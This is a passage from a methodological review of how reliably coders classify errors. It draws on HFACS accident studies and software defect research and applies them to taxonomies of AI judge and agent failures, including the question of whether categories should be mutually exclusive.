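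Ergai had also tested an earlier set of 114 statements on ten graduate students and reworded those that most of them misclassified or that many found ambiguous. The students reported tiring at around statement 100, so the final set had 95. Two weeks after the first session, 59 of the 125 professionals coded the same statements again.

| | Four levels | 19 categories |
|---|---|---|
| Different coders, percent agreement | 84.8% | 68.7% |
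| Different coders, alpha | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| Same coder after two weeks, percent agreement | 90.2% | 78.5% |
| Same coder after two weeks, alpha | 0.87 | 0.77 |

After two weeks, the average coder changed the category of about one statement in five. Coders are unlikely to agree with one another more often than they agree with themselves, so this sets a rough upper limit on agreement between coders.

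Alpha for individual categories ranged from 0.46 to 0.82. The lowest values were for decision errors (0.46), planned inappropriate operations (0.49), inadequate supervision (0.51), supervisory violations (0.53) and skill-based errors (0.56). The highest were for the physical environment and for failure to correct a known problem.

Coders disagreed about individual statements for several reasons. One statement described a forklift driver who underestimated the weight of a container. About 73% of coders called this a perceptual error and 20% a decision error, and it was unclear from the statement whether the driver had misjudged the load by eye or planned badly. Another statement described a construction worker smoking marijuana at work without the managers' knowledge. Half of the coders chose "exceptional violation", but 31% chose a physical or mental state, apparently because they classified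 the drug's effect instead of the act. For a statement about a supervisor who used unauthorised pesticides, about 11% chose "routine violation", perhaps because they overlooked the offender's role.

Three statements described more than one cause despite the pilot tests. In one, a noise distracted an electrical operator, who forgot to take readings. Coders split between skill-based error (44%), physical environment (30%) and adverse mental state (22%), and each answer fits part of the statement. Dropping these three statements raised the overall alpha only from 0.67 to 0.68, as did dropping the five coders with the most unusual answers, so most of the disagreement came from the other statements and coders.

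### Lower agreement on ordinary reports

Olsen (2011), in *Coding ATC incident data using HFACS*, tested HFACS in military air traffic control. Four controllers and three human factors specialists taught themselves the scheme from a workbook and classified the findings in 14 incident reports. According to Ergai's summary, the controllers agreed on 36.1% of categories and the specialists on 34.5%. For the scheme's four levels, agreement was 64.8% among controllers and 56.4% among specialists. The specialists' background evidently did not help them agree, although seven people are too few to compare the professions closely.

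An earlier test by Olsen and Shorrock, also summarised in Ergai's thesis, used an Australian military variant. Eleven controllers classified two reports and agreed on 39.9% of categories and 19.8% of the finer codes. Four people who recoded five reports between 4 and 20 months later matched their own earlier categories less than half the time.

The US military version, with 147 nanocodes, is even more demanding to use. O'Connor gave 123 naval aviators a summary of one of two real accidents and asked which nanocodes applied. The aviators worked alone, for a grade, after two hours of practice with the scheme. O'Connor measured agreement on each nanocode with a coefficient that compares the spread of the answers with the spread coin tosses would produce, and set a threshold of 0.6. On a yes-or-no question, about 89% of coders must give the same answer to reach 0.6.

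Seven nanocodes for one accident and ten for the other had the support of at least half the aviators. None of these 17 reached the threshold, but the threshold is strict, since "overconfidence" missed it even though 86% of the aviators chose it. The comparison with experts is stronger evidence of poor agreement. Two human factors experts settled on 21 nanocodes for one accident and 26 for the other, and the aviators agreed with them significantly more often than chance on only 6 of the 21 and 9 of the 26.

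O'Connor, Walliser and Philips (2010), in *Evaluation of a human factors analysis and classification system*, had 22 officers classify an incident from an interview with someone who had been involved. Mean kappa was 0.75, but at least half of the officers agreed on only 22.5% of the selected nanocodes. Ergai identifies the coefficient as a version of kappa that, like PABAK, sets chance agreement on yes-or-no questions at 50%. That would explain the high value, because nearly everyone rejected most of the nanocodes.

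Real accident boards discuss the evidence before choosing codes, so O'Connor's aviators might have been at a disadvantage working alone. O'Connor and Walker tested this in *Evaluation of a Human Factors Analysis and Classification System* (2011) by dividing 204 aviation safety students into 30 groups and giving each group evidence from one of two accidents. The groups still disagreed with one another. Average agreement was at least 50% for 91.0% of the unselected nanocodes but for only 14.6% of the selected ones.

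Cotter and Yesilbas (2018), in *An Attribute Agreement Method for HFACS Inter-Rater Reliability Assessment*, trained three instructor pilots on the military version of HFACS and then had them classify 347 Air Force accident reports. The pilots agreed on 72.4% of codes in the last round of training, but on only 53.3% in a random sample taken from the reports afterwards. Within that sample, each pilot agreed with their own labels 79% to 93% of the time. The pilots may have come to interpret the definitions differently, or the training cases may have been easier.

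### The exchange of letters

Cohen, Wiegmann and Shappell (2015), in *Evaluating the Reliability of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, reviewed 14 papers published between 2001 and 2014 and concluded that most reported acceptable reliability. Reliability was higher when coders had more training, when samples were larger and when researchers kept close to the original scheme. Wiegmann and Shappell developed the scheme.

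Burnham (2017), of the US Air Force Safety Center, objected in a letter to the journal that the review had listed O'Connor's three studies as "Reliable" when the studies had reached a different conclusion. The review had relied on overall values, which were high because coders agreed on which nanocodes to reject. For example, if two coders each choose 15 of the 147 nanocodes and have none in common, they still agree on rejecting the other 117, which is 80% agreement.

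Burnham also reported that eight of the 14 papers had not specifically examined reliability, and that five of the other six found the scheme unreliable. Without the papers on the military version, three remained. Two of these found poor reliability, and the third found good reliability but had only two raters. Burnham added that in October 2015 the Air Force had stopped using the military version for two classes of ground accident because it was unreliable.

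In a reply printed with the letter, Shappell argued that poor agreement on nanocodes does not show that the 19 HFACS categories are unreliable, because nanocodes are not part of HFACS. Organisations write their own, which vary in number and type. Shappell also listed features of the weaker studies that could have lowered agreement, including little training, few accident cases and a requirement to find the causes before classifying them. Shappell cited the published version of Ergai's study as evidence that well-trained coders can reach acceptable agreement, and called it imprudent to abandon the whole framework instead of cutting down the 147 nanocodes.

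Burnham's objection to the overall values is sound, because an accident analyst needs to know which causes coders found, and agreement that a cause was absent is little help with that. Shappell is right that categories and nanocodes need separate tests. Two aviators who choose "overconfidence" and "complacency" disagree on the nanocode but agree on the category, because both nanocodes belong to it. However, if nanocodes are not part of HFACS, high average agreement on them cannot count in favour of HFACS either. O'Connor's figures for each category in the study of 123 aviators are such averages. The reply also does not undermine Olsen's result, because Olsen's coders used the original categories.

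### Which differences in design matter

| Study | Coders and preparation | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ergai | 125 professionals, two-day course | 95 short statements | 69% agreement on categories |
| Olsen | 7 controllers and specialists, workbook | Findings in 14 reports | 35–36% agreement on categories |
| O'Connor | 123 aviators, two hours of practice | Summary of one accident | No widely chosen nanocode reached the threshold |
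| O'Connor and colleagues | 22 officers | Interview about one incident | At least half agreed on 22.5% of selected nanocodes |
| O'Connor and Walker | 30 groups that conferred | Evidence from one accident | At least 50% agreement on 14.6% of selected nanocodes |
| Cotter and Yesilbas | 3 pilots, training with checks | 347 accident reports | 53% agreement on a later sample |

**The number of categories** has the clearest effect because it can be compared for the same coders and cases. When coders chose among the categories instead of the four levels, agreement fell by 16 percentage points in Ergai's study and by 22 and 29 points in Olsen's two groups. Some drop is unavoidable because each category belongs to one level, so coders who agree on the level can still choose different categories. Ergai's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, also fell, so a change in chance agreement doesn't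 explain the whole drop.

**Finding the causes** is a separate task from classifying them. Coders who read a whole report can disagree about what went wrong before they classify anything. Ergai cites an estimate by Ross and colleagues that reliability is 10% lower with actual reports than with causes that a researcher has already extracted. But this cannot explain why Ergai's coders agreed more than Olsen's, since Olsen had also identified the findings in advance. Ergai's coders may have had clearer statements to classify, learned more from a course than Olsen's did from a workbook, or both.

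**Training** probably helps, but these studies cannot show by how much. O'Connor notes that raters in several of the more successful HFACS studies had 10 to 16 hours of instruction, while the naval aviators had two. But those raters also had fewer codes to learn. The drop in Cotter and Yesilbas's study suggests that high agreement on the last day of training may not last once the real coding begins.

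The choice of agreement statistic matters much more for some designs than for others. Ergai gave each of the 19 categories equal numbers of statements, so coders would agree by chance only about 5% of the time. Percent agreement (0.69) and alpha (0.67) were therefore nearly the same. Average agreement over 147 nanocodes, by contrast, mostly reflects coders agreeing that a code plainly doesn't apply.

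**Discussion before coding** lets one group agree on an answer, but O'Connor and Walker's result suggests that another group may agree on a different one. A second group therefore needs to test a consensus label, just as a second person would test one person's label.

The developers' involvement may also have influenced the results. Shappell sat on Ergai's thesis committee, HFACS Inc. ran the course, and the journal version lists both developers as co-authors. The course instructors did not help write the survey, which removes one source of bias. Independent results with the original categories are mixed. Olsen's coders agreed poorly, but Ergai summarises a study by Li and Harris of 523 accidents in Taiwan's air force in which a pilot and a psychologist agreed 72% to 96% of the time on individual categories, with kappa between 0.44 and 0.83.

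### Revising a scheme for outdoor accidents

Researchers can make use of a failed test, as they did with a scheme for classifying the causes of accidents in organised outdoor activities such as kayaking and rock climbing. In *A Test of a Systems Theory-Based Incident Coding Taxonomy for Risk Managers*, Goode, Salmon and colleagues wanted risk managers to be able to code their own reports with little training. Their prototype had ten broad codes, which divided into narrower ones and then into 325 specific causes. Fourteen managers and other staff with safety responsibilities each read ten one-page reports, identified the causes and chose codes for them.

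Goode and colleagues used the same coefficient as O'Connor but left out any code that nobody had chosen, so that agreement on codes that were easy to reject would not inflate the average as much. Agreement was reasonable for the ten broad codes and poor for the specific ones. For one report, the 14 coders chose 81 different specific causes between them, and on average only 17.2% of the coders chose each one. Fatigue was the only cause that all 14 chose. For another report, one coder chose 7 specific causes and another chose 67.

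Several faults in the scheme contributed to disagreement between coders. One coder gave four codes to someone's failure to wear a helmet, because the scheme had separate codes for unused equipment, misused equipment, missing protective clothing and failure to follow procedures. Coders also disagreed about whether misused equipment was a fault of the equipment or of the person using it. A tired instructor could fall under both "fatigue" and "mental fatigue". Many coders needed more than an hour for each report, though the researchers had expected about 20 minutes.

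Some coders also inferred causes that may have been correct but that the reports contained no evidence for. One blamed government or regulators for every incident, on the grounds that the outdoor sector had no enforceable standards. Others reasoned that an instructor's mistake must reflect poor management. Goode and colleagues suggest adding criteria for how much evidence a coder needs before assigning a cause.

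In *Which code is it?*, Taylor, Goode and colleagues (2015) tested a revised version on 13 human factors experts, who coded three reports. Agreement was much better. The revision may explain the improvement, but this time the coders were experts and had fewer reports to read, so the two tests do not isolate its effect. The experts still confused certain codes, put some people in the wrong categories and went beyond the information in the reports. A clearer list of codes and more expertise evidently did not stop coders from filling gaps with their own knowledge.

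### Confused categories in software defects

Software engineers can usually inspect a defect directly, so classifying defects involves less guesswork than coding accidents. In *The Repeatability of Code Defect Classifications*, El Emam and Wieczorek (1998) studied code inspections at a German company that was building a data analysis program. The inspectors worked in pairs. Each searched the code alone and assigned every defect they found to one of 11 types, and then the two met to agree on a final list. The types were adapted for the project from Orthogonal Defect Classification, an IBM method that sorts defects by the kind of correction they need.

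The two pairs of inspectors, three people in all, logged 605 defects. Kappa was 0.66 for one pair and 0.82 for the other. In the lower-scoring set, the inspectors tended to confuse "assignment" with "data", and developers on the project said they had trouble telling them apart too. "Assignment" covered declarations, duplicate names, scope and limits, while "data" covered structure, content and declarations, so a faulty variable declaration could go under either.

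When El Emam and Wieczorek merged the "assignment" and "data" defect types, kappa rose from 0.66 to 0.73 for one pair of coders and stayed at 0.82 for the other. They recommend either merging the types permanently or clarifying the boundary between them. Merging is simpler, but it would lose a useful distinction if the two types called for different preventive measures.

These figures cover only the defects that both inspectors found independently, which were 99 of 432 in one set and 41 of 173 in the other. Defects that two people notice may be easier to classify. El Emam and Wieczorek therefore simulated how each inspector would have labelled the defects that only the other had found, based on that inspector's past choices. Across 1,000 runs, kappa averaged 0.80 and 0.76 for the two sets and almost never fell to 0.6. This makes it less likely that the original figures seriously overstate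 agreement, but the simulation assumes that inspectors would classify the defects they missed much like the ones they found. The higher kappa also rests on only 41 defects, most of them problems with comments and other documentation, so it is weak evidence about the rarer types.

### What to expect from coders of AI evaluator errors

Ergai's results suggest that coders who classify AI judges' errors will agree about 85% of the time on a few broad groups and 70% on about 20 categories if they have good training and short, clear descriptions of each error. Olsen's results suggest agreement closer to 60% on broad groups and 35% on finer categories if coders learn from a written codebook and work on ordinary cases. These figures are rough because agreement depends on the categories, but most studies of AI judges have conditions closer to Olsen's than to Ergai's.

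The few figures for AI errors are mixed. Dong and colleagues' two AI coders agreed less on why an agent had failed than on whether it had, which fits the pattern of lower agreement on finer questions. Wang and colleagues' two raters disagreed on only one of 30 judge errors, a better result than almost any in the accident record. Their seven categories may be unusually clear, but the sample is too small to rule out that the errors were easy to classify or that the raters shared an understanding other coders would lack. Testing the categories with new coders and new errors would show which explanation is right.

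Ergai's results only partly support the idea that coders agree on visible faults and disagree on mental ones. Coders agreed well on the physical environment and poorly on decision errors, but they agreed better on "adverse mental state" (0.68) than on "inadequate supervision" (0.51), which sounds easier to observe. Overlap between categories also seems to matter. A codebook for judge errors that lists "insufficient checking" beside "overlooked a condition" and "relied on the last screenshot" would probably have the same problem, because a judge that makes either of the last two errors has also checked too little.

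Coders of AI errors have some advantages over coders of accidents. An accident usually has several causes, and much of the disagreement in the studies by O'Connor and by Goode and colleagues was about which ones to list. An AI judge's error begins with a single wrong verdict, so researchers can give every coder the same list of cases and ask for one main fault in each. Coders can also use saved inputs to check suspicions that a one-page accident report would leave unresolved.

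Other differences make the task harder. Nobody has investigated the run and written up the findings, so the coder may have to search dozens of screenshots for the point where the judge went wrong. Ergai's study avoided this extraction problem by using short statements. Coders of AI errors may also have only the codebook in common, whereas aviators and safety professionals share training and vocabulary.

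The software study is the closest parallel, since both inspectors could examine the faulty code. But Orthogonal Defect Classification depends on knowing what correction the code needs, which a programmer can often see. Coders may not know whether a judge's error calls for a better prompt, more screenshots or a different model until someone has tried them. Until then, classifying errors by their remedy will involve as much guesswork as classifying accidents by the pilot's state of mind.

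## Whether categories should be mutually exclusive

Categories are mutually exclusive if each error can belong to only one of them. Exclusive categories are easy to count, and many taxonomies require them. But an AI judge can overlook part of a task and invent an event in the same verdict. A coder who may give only one label then needs a rule for choosing it, and that rule can determine which category looks most common. It is usually safer to record every category that applies, and to require exclusivity only among the answers to a single question, such as whether an error was a miss or a false alarm.

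### What people mean by overlap

Researchers say that categories overlap in three situations, which need different remedies.

Two definitions may describe the same error, as "assignment" and "data" did for faulty declarations in El Emam and Wieczorek's study. One definition may also include the other, as "insufficient checking" includes "relied on the last screenshot". If coders may apply both labels, they will count one error twice. The researchers need to merge the definitions or rewrite them so that they don't overlap.

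Two distinct errors may occur in the same unit. The judge in the cereal case overlooked the instruction to buy the cereal and also reported a purchase that never happened. Clearer definitions would not remove this overlap, because both labels are correct. Researchers can allow both labels on one unit, or code smaller units so that each error is labeled separately.

In other cases there may be only one error, but the coder cannot tell which one it is. If nobody had saved the judge's input in the folder case, a coder could not tell whether the judge overlooked the earlier screenshot or never received it. Recording both explanations would count the coder's doubt as a second error. The error is better labeled "undetermined" until someone finds the evidence to identify it.

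These situations are easier to tell apart if coders quote evidence for each label. Two labels that rest on the same sentence for the same reason suggest duplicate definitions, while labels that rest on different passages suggest distinct errors. A note such as "A or B" suggests the coder was unsure which label applied.

### Duplicate categories in TRAIL

When two definitions duplicate each other, one error can fit both categories. TRAIL is a collection of 148 agent runs in which annotators marked 841 errors, and its taxonomy has more than 20 categories arranged in branches. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (Madvil, Dym and colleagues, 2026) points to two categories in different branches that overlap. "Goal Deviation", under planning and coordination, means that "the system deviated from the task or the subtask". "Instruction Non-compliance", under reasoning, means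 that it "failed to perform the task provided and instead did something else". An agent that does something other than its task meets both definitions.

In one TRAIL run, a model skipped the search tool that its plan called for and answered from memory. The annotators labeled this step as both a goal deviation, which they rated high in severity, and non-compliance, which they rated medium. Anyone who adds up TRAIL's errors will therefore count the skipped search twice, once as a planning problem and once as a reasoning problem. In their note on the goal deviation, the annotators also mention that the model fabricated its output, which is a separate fault that neither category name describes.

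Madvil and colleagues do not report how often this happens, so the example shows that the definitions overlap but not how much the overlap distorts TRAIL's totals. They also have a stake, because they had to translate their own system's findings into TRAIL's categories for scoring. Still, anyone can check the complaint against the two definitions.

Allowing only one label per step would not, on its own, have fixed the duplication between TRAIL's planning and reasoning categories. Some annotators would have chosen one category and some the other, so the duplication would have appeared as disagreement between annotators. With both labels allowed, it appears as two categories that are often assigned together. Researchers can look for duplicates by listing the pairs of categories that annotators most often assign together and reading a sample of the cases.

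### The case for exclusive categories

Textbooks on content analysis usually require categories to be exhaustive, so that every case has a place, and mutually exclusive. One reason is that the shares of such categories sum to 100%, so a reader can see how much of the total each one accounts for. Another is that common statistical tests, such as the chi-squared test for comparing two distributions, assume that each case appears in only one cell of the table. Ordinary kappa also requires a single label per case.

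Exclusive categories also help set priorities. If each error has one label, a manager can assign it to one team, and the teams' workloads add up to the total. If most errors have three labels, it is harder to decide where to start.

Krippendorff also argues that requiring mutually exclusive categories exposes weak instructions. A coder who gives two codes where the rules allow one may be careless, uncertain or unable to decide, or the instructions may be ambiguous. Researchers can therefore use double codes to locate possible problems. Krippendorff considers an agreement figure calculated from such data to be an approximation, unfit to publish until someone has investigated the double codes.

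But Krippendorff requires exclusivity only within a *semantic domain*, a set of concepts that answer the same question, so a passage that involves several domains can take several labels. A sentence in which someone diagnoses someone else with an illness involves the domains of medical professional, patient and illness. Each domain has its own exclusive codes, so a coder can record both the patient and the illness. With a list of judge errors that mixes "false alarm", "ignored an earlier screen" and "vague scoring form", a coder has to choose between the direction of an error, its visible form and a contributing condition, even though these answer different questions.

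### The case against

The most obvious objection to mutually exclusive categories is that an error can have several causes. Ergai's coders chose three different categories for the case of an electrical operator who forgot to take readings because of a noise, and each category left out something a safety manager would want to know.

In *Sorting Things Out*, a study of classification systems in medicine, government and other fields, Bowker and Star (1999) describe an ideal system as one with consistent principles, mutually exclusive categories and a place for everything. None of the working systems they examined met these requirements, and they "doubt that any ever could". People disagree about the categories, ignore or misunderstand them, and mix incompatible principles. For example, a library may follow a consistent catalogue and still keep its bestsellers on a separate shelf, and one author's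 computer had overlapping folders called "to do" and "teaching stuff to do".

This evidence shows that working systems are untidy, but not that designers should stop trying to separate categories. A library has a good reason to give each book one place, since a single copy can't stand on two shelves, but the designers of a database of judge errors can store every label and decide later which ones to use in a particular table.

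Allowing several labels also has drawbacks. Bowker and Star describe the dispute over a 1997 US directive that let people choose more than one racial category in government data. People who identified as multiracial marched in support, but many civil rights groups opposed it because they feared that distinctions important for policy would disappear. A table of software errors doesn't involve identity or rights, but in both cases, counts from before and after a change in the number of permitted labels are hard to compare, even if the people or errors have not changed.

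### How the order of tests changes a count

Suppose coders examine 100 errors by an AI judge for two faults. Fault A is overlooking a condition in the task, and fault B is inventing an event. Of the 100 errors, 40 fit only A, 10 fit only B, and 50 fit both.

| Counting method | A | B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test for A first, and stop if it fits | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Test for B first, and stop if it fits | 40 | 60 | 100 |
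| Record every label that fits | 90 | 60 | 150 |

The same 100 errors can support the claim that overlooked conditions are nine times as common as invented events, or that invented events are more common. Whichever rule a researcher uses, A's exclusive count must lie within these limits:

$$n_{A\text{ only}} \;\le\; \text{count of } A \;\le\; n_{A\text{ only}} + n_{\text{both}}$$

The width of the range is the number of errors that fit both categories. A ranks above B under every rule only if the errors that fit A alone outnumber all the errors that fit B. Here 40 errors fit A alone and 60 fit B, so the ranking depends on the rule.

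Coders can reach high agreement by sharing a rule about which category to test for first, but the choice of rule is still arbitrary. Two coders who both test for A first will produce identical labels, and so will two who both test for B first. If one coder uses each order, they will agree on only 50 of the 100 errors and have a kappa of 0.14, even though they found the same faults.

How many errors a repair removes depends on how the faults combine. If either fault alone is enough to produce a wrong verdict, fixing A removes only the 40 errors without fault B, and fixing B removes only the 10 without fault A. If the 50 shared errors needed both faults, fixing A removes 90 and fixing B removes 60. In either case, and in any mixture of the two, fixing A removes 30 more errors than fixing B. A table that tests for B first would therefore lead engineers to choose the less useful repair. The full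 breakdown of 40, 10 and 50 avoids this mistake and takes no more space than the other tables.

### Six orders, two winners

Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, found this problem in real data. The study set out to learn how twelve language models fail at school-level maths problems in eleven languages. A fixed inspector, itself a language model, read each solution and looked separately for evidence of three faults:

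- **Compositional Collapse:** the model notices a required part of the problem, then drops or misapplies it.
- **Reasoning Drift:** the early steps are right, but a later step introduces an error that spreads through the rest.
- **Format Instability:** the output breaks a required format.

A fourth category, Mismodeling, covered whatever was left. To reduce the evidence to one label, a program tested for the faults in a fixed order, starting with Collapse, and stopped at the first match. Collapse came out as the most common failure in every model.

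Of 1,546 failures, 775 (50.1%) had evidence for more than one category, and 761 of those had evidence for Collapse and Drift only. When Beesetty reversed the order of the tests for these two categories and changed nothing else, Drift became the most common failure in eleven of the twelve models. Mismodeling has no test of its own, so the tests for the other three categories can be run in six orders. Across these orders, Collapse's share of failures ranged from 26.4% to 76.4% and Drift's from 14.9% to 64.7%. Collapse was the most common category in three of the orders, and Drift in the other three.

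The order in which the categories are tested also affects comparisons between models. When Collapse is tested first, it accounts for 90.2% of Neural-Chat-7b's failures, the highest share of any model, and 62.5% of Claude Sonnet 5's. When Drift is tested first, Sonnet 5 has the highest share of Collapse, at 51.6%, while Neural-Chat-7b's share drops to roughly 18%, as inferred from the published figures. A researcher could therefore conclude that Collapse is mainly a weakness of the poorer model or of the better one, depending on which category the program tests first.

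Some of the overlap comes from weak models. Four of the twelve models solved fewer than 10% of the problems and contributed 740 of the failures. Among the other eight, 38.7% of failures fit several categories, which is still enough to change many rankings. Sonnet 5 had the least overlap, at 10.9%, but it was also the inspector, so it sorted its own failures. Beesetty could not tell whether those failures were easier to separate.

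The definitions probably made overlap likely. If a model correctly identifies part of a problem but drops it three steps later, its early steps are right and a later one is wrong, so a single mistake can meet both definitions. Other solutions may contain two separate mistakes. The count of 761 does not distinguish these cases, but comparing the passages the inspector quoted for each fault would help.

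Beesetty withdrew the claim that Collapse dominates and instead reported the share of failures with any evidence of Collapse, which ranged from 50.0% to 90.2% across the models. This share does not depend on the order of the tests, but it does depend on the inspector, whose Collapse labels native speakers mostly failed to reproduce. The study covers only eight problem structures and one home-made taxonomy, so categories in other studies may overlap much less. But the order of the tests can affect the results of any program that stops at the first match, and a researcher who has kept the evidence for each category can check for this by rerunning the program with the tests in another order.

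### Priority rules and causes of death

Researchers who need a single label have several ways to choose it, and those who do not can keep every label. In the example of 100 errors, the options give these results:

| Remedy | A | B | What the coder has to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority rule, A before B | 90 | 10 | Whether each fault is present |
| Earliest decisive fault | 40 to 90 | 10 to 60 | Which fault came first, and whether it decided the verdict |
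| One primary label plus all others | 40 to 90 as primary, 90 in all | 10 to 60 as primary, 60 in all | Which fault matters most |
| Independent yes-or-no labels | 90 | 60 | Whether each fault is present |
| Exclusive answers within each facet | 90 on one facet | 60 on another | Which answer fits each question |

The last row applies only if A and B belong to different facets. If they belong to the same facet, the coder needs another remedy for the 50 shared errors.

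A priority rule ranks the categories in advance, and coders apply the highest one that fits. The rule is quick and easy to reproduce, and it makes sense if the ranking has a purpose. For example, a company might rank faults by severity so that no dangerous error ends up under a trivial heading. Each category's count is then the number of errors that had that fault and no worse one. If the ranking has no stated purpose, like the original order in Beesetty's program, the counts have no clear interpretation.

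Death statistics have long relied on rules for choosing one category when several apply. A death certificate often lists several conditions, but the main national tables count each death once. In the first half of the twentieth century, US statisticians used a manual that specified which condition to count for each combination. In 1949 they adopted an international rule based on the *underlying cause*, the disease or injury that began the chain of events leading to death. If the doctor writes on the certificate that a fall caused a broken hip, which caused a blood clot in the lung, the tables count the fall. Detailed rules cover certificates that are vague or list conditions in an implausible order.

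The recorded US death rate from diabetes dropped sharply in 1949, largely because a new rule for choosing the cause of death replaced an old manual that had given diabetes priority over many other conditions. Someone who read the totals without knowing about the new rule could have mistaken the drop for medical progress.

Counting only the underlying cause of each death still leaves out the other conditions that contributed. Diabetes, for example, contributes to many deaths that begin with another disease, and it appears on several times as many US death certificates as the number that list it as the underlying cause. Statistical agencies therefore keep every condition on each certificate as well as the underlying cause they selected. Counting one cause per death makes the totals add up to the number of deaths, while the full list lets researchers study how often a disease contributed at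 all.

The same arrangement would suit judge errors. A doctor, who may have treated the patient, usually writes the chain on a death certificate, but a judge's error comes with no such account, so a coder has to reconstruct the order of events from the record.

### The earliest failure that the agent did not recover from

Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to AI agents in *AGENTRX*. They collected 170 failed runs from 11 kinds of task, including customer service and the repair of cloud services. Annotators first marked every failure in a run, including those that the agent later corrected. They then chose the *critical failure*, the first one in the causal chain that the agent did not recover from, and gave it exactly one of nine categories. In ambiguous cases, they used a checklist of yes-or-no questions to choose between similar categories. To distinguish a failure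 to follow the plan from a misunderstanding of the user's intent, for example, they asked whether the plan itself was correct.

The rule prevents coders from choosing the most obvious fault. In one run, the agent directing the others wrongly assumed that a PDF had been downloaded and planned its next steps accordingly. Much later, at step 51, a safety filter blocked the run. An AI judge working with AgentRx blamed the filter, but the annotators blamed the false assumption about the download, because that was where the run had gone wrong.

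It also excludes early faults that did no lasting harm. In another dataset, one run's failure was attributed to its web-browsing agent. Barke and colleagues found that the system had recovered from that problem by switching to an agent that reads files, and that a false file path later caused the run to fail. Under a rule of selecting the first failure of any kind, the web-browsing problem would have been selected.

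Three annotators independently coded 30 runs with a mean kappa of 0.89, which is high for nine categories. But 30 runs is only about three per category. The runs also came from three kinds of task in which no critical failure was an "invalid invocation" (a badly formed tool call), so the sample could not show whether annotators recognise that category.

The rule leaves most failures out of the main table. Annotators marked 402 failures in the 125 runs from those three kinds of task, and only 125 were counted as critical. Barke and colleagues still keep the complete list for each run. Madvil and colleagues object that methods of this type look for the most suspicious step and miss other problems that occur at the same time. An engineer who fixes the critical failure may see a new run fail at the next fault on the list.

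"Did not recover" can also be hard to establish. A coder knows that the agent failed after a certain step, but has to judge whether a later decision could still have saved the run. Longer runs contain more of these decisions.

The same approach could work for a judge that writes its reasoning before its verdict. Coders would look for the earliest false statement whose correction would have changed the verdict, and could test their choice by correcting that statement, as in the folder case. In the cereal case, the statement would probably be the claim that the agent had purchased the cereal. Coders can't use this approach if the judge returns only "pass" or "fail", because they have no sequence of statements to examine.

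### A primary label and all the others

In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied 536 failed runs in which several AI agents worked together on web tasks. Three annotators independently recorded which of four categories applied, with no limit on the number, and then chose a primary one. The instructions ranked no category above another. Annotators chose the category that the evidence best supported as a guide to repair, and they did not have to claim that it was the root cause.

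A fourth annotator reviewed the evidence and decided the final labels, which average 2.77 categories per run:

| Category | Runs with this as the primary label | Runs with this label at all |
|---|---|---|
| Broke a constraint of the task | 125 | 439 |
| Repeated itself or stalled | 69 | 288 |
| Left a technical or other runtime problem unresolved | 203 | 289 |
| Plan, action and outcome did not match | 139 | 466 |
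| **Total** | **536** | **1,482** |

Unresolved problems were the most common primary label (first column), but they occurred in almost as few runs as the rarest category (second column). When an unresolved problem was present, it was usually the best guide to repair. Mismatches between plan, action and outcome occurred in 87% of runs but were the primary label in only 26%. The first column is therefore more useful for deciding what to repair first, and the second for judging how widespread a fault is.

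Fleiss' kappa among the three original annotators was 0.62 for the primary label and 0.57 for the exact set of labels. The average pair of annotators agreed on the primary label 90% of the time but on the exact set only 65% of the time, and most of that gap is due to chance agreement. A kappa of 0.62 with 90% agreement implies that the annotators gave at least 73% of their primary labels to the same category, but the largest category in the final table has only 38%. The final primary labels must therefore differ considerably from the ones whose agreement Luan and colleagues measured, and nobody has tested whether another reviewer would reach the same final labels.

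*Ask Your Advisor* (Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues, 2026) used the same arrangement on more than 1,600 failed runs, with a language model assigning labels from a taxonomy of 14 failure modes. The paper bases its main comparisons on the primary label and uses the other labels as supporting detail. A human check matched the model's primary label on 35 of 40 runs, but on only 7 of the 10 runs from the system the paper proposes. The check did not cover the other labels, so the supporting detail is less certain than the main comparisons.

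### Separate yes-or-no questions

Researchers can drop the primary label and ask coders about each category separately. Coders then have no ties to break, and the order of the questions doesn't affect how errors are counted. Researchers can still apply a priority rule to the answers later, but they can't recover the missing labels if the dataset kept only one per error.

Some categories may be coded less reliably than others. In Luan and colleagues' study, kappa was about 0.7 for three of the four categories but only 0.37 for "repeated itself or stalled". Coders had difficulty deciding when a repeated action becomes a fault. Under the study's guide, one justified retry does not count, nor does an attempt with new information. The agent must repeat itself after the record has shown that the plan cannot work. A run with an unresolved problem but no such repetition belongs only under the unresolved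 problem. Agreement was low despite this rule, perhaps because coders had to decide when the plan had become hopeless.

Coders also forget labels. The fourth annotator added 123 labels that none of the other three had given, 86 of them for repetition or stalling, and removed 69 that at least one had given. Labels are easier to miss when coders may tick any number of boxes than when they must choose a single category. Requiring a "yes" or "no" for each category makes such omissions less likely.

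Coders can also find faults that aren't there. Beesetty notes that telling an inspector to look for evidence of every fault encourages them to find something. If a coder answers "yes" too readily on all categories, every category looks common and co-occurrence is high. Testing coders on a sample of cases with none of the faults would reveal this.

If two categories have duplicate definitions, coders using yes-or-no labels would still count the same error twice. In the TRAIL example, they would correctly answer "yes" to both "Goal Deviation" and "Instruction Non-compliance" for the skipped search.

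### One answer to each question

Facets keep most of the advantages of exclusivity without forcing coders to choose between answers to different questions. For Ergai's electrical operator, coders would record "forgot to take readings" under what the operator did wrong and "noise" under what made the error more likely. The shares still sum to 100% within each facet.

Beesetty's two main categories could also become facets. Collapse mostly describes what went wrong (a whole part of the problem disappeared or was misused), while drift mostly describes when (after a correct start). One question could be whether the earliest error was a dropped part, a faulty calculation or something else, and another could be whether it came at the start or later. A dropped part after a correct start would then have one answer to each question, and the order in which a program read the answers would not matter.

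But a judge can still make two errors that fall under the same facet. In the cereal case, overlooking the instruction and inventing the purchase are both answers on the visible-form facet. A researcher can code each false or missing statement separately, or allow several answers on that facet and report how often coders gave more than one. Adding a facet just to separate two categories is rarely worthwhile, because coders then have to answer another question for every error.

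### When coders disagree about the cause

All these remedies assume that coders could agree on the right labels if they had good instructions and enough evidence. Kim and colleagues (2026) reject this assumption for questions about cause in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, because several strategies may be reasonable for the same task, and people who expect different strategies will blame different steps. In one example, an analyst who thinks the agents should have searched the web first blames an early decision to write code, while another analyst accepts that decision and blames a later step.

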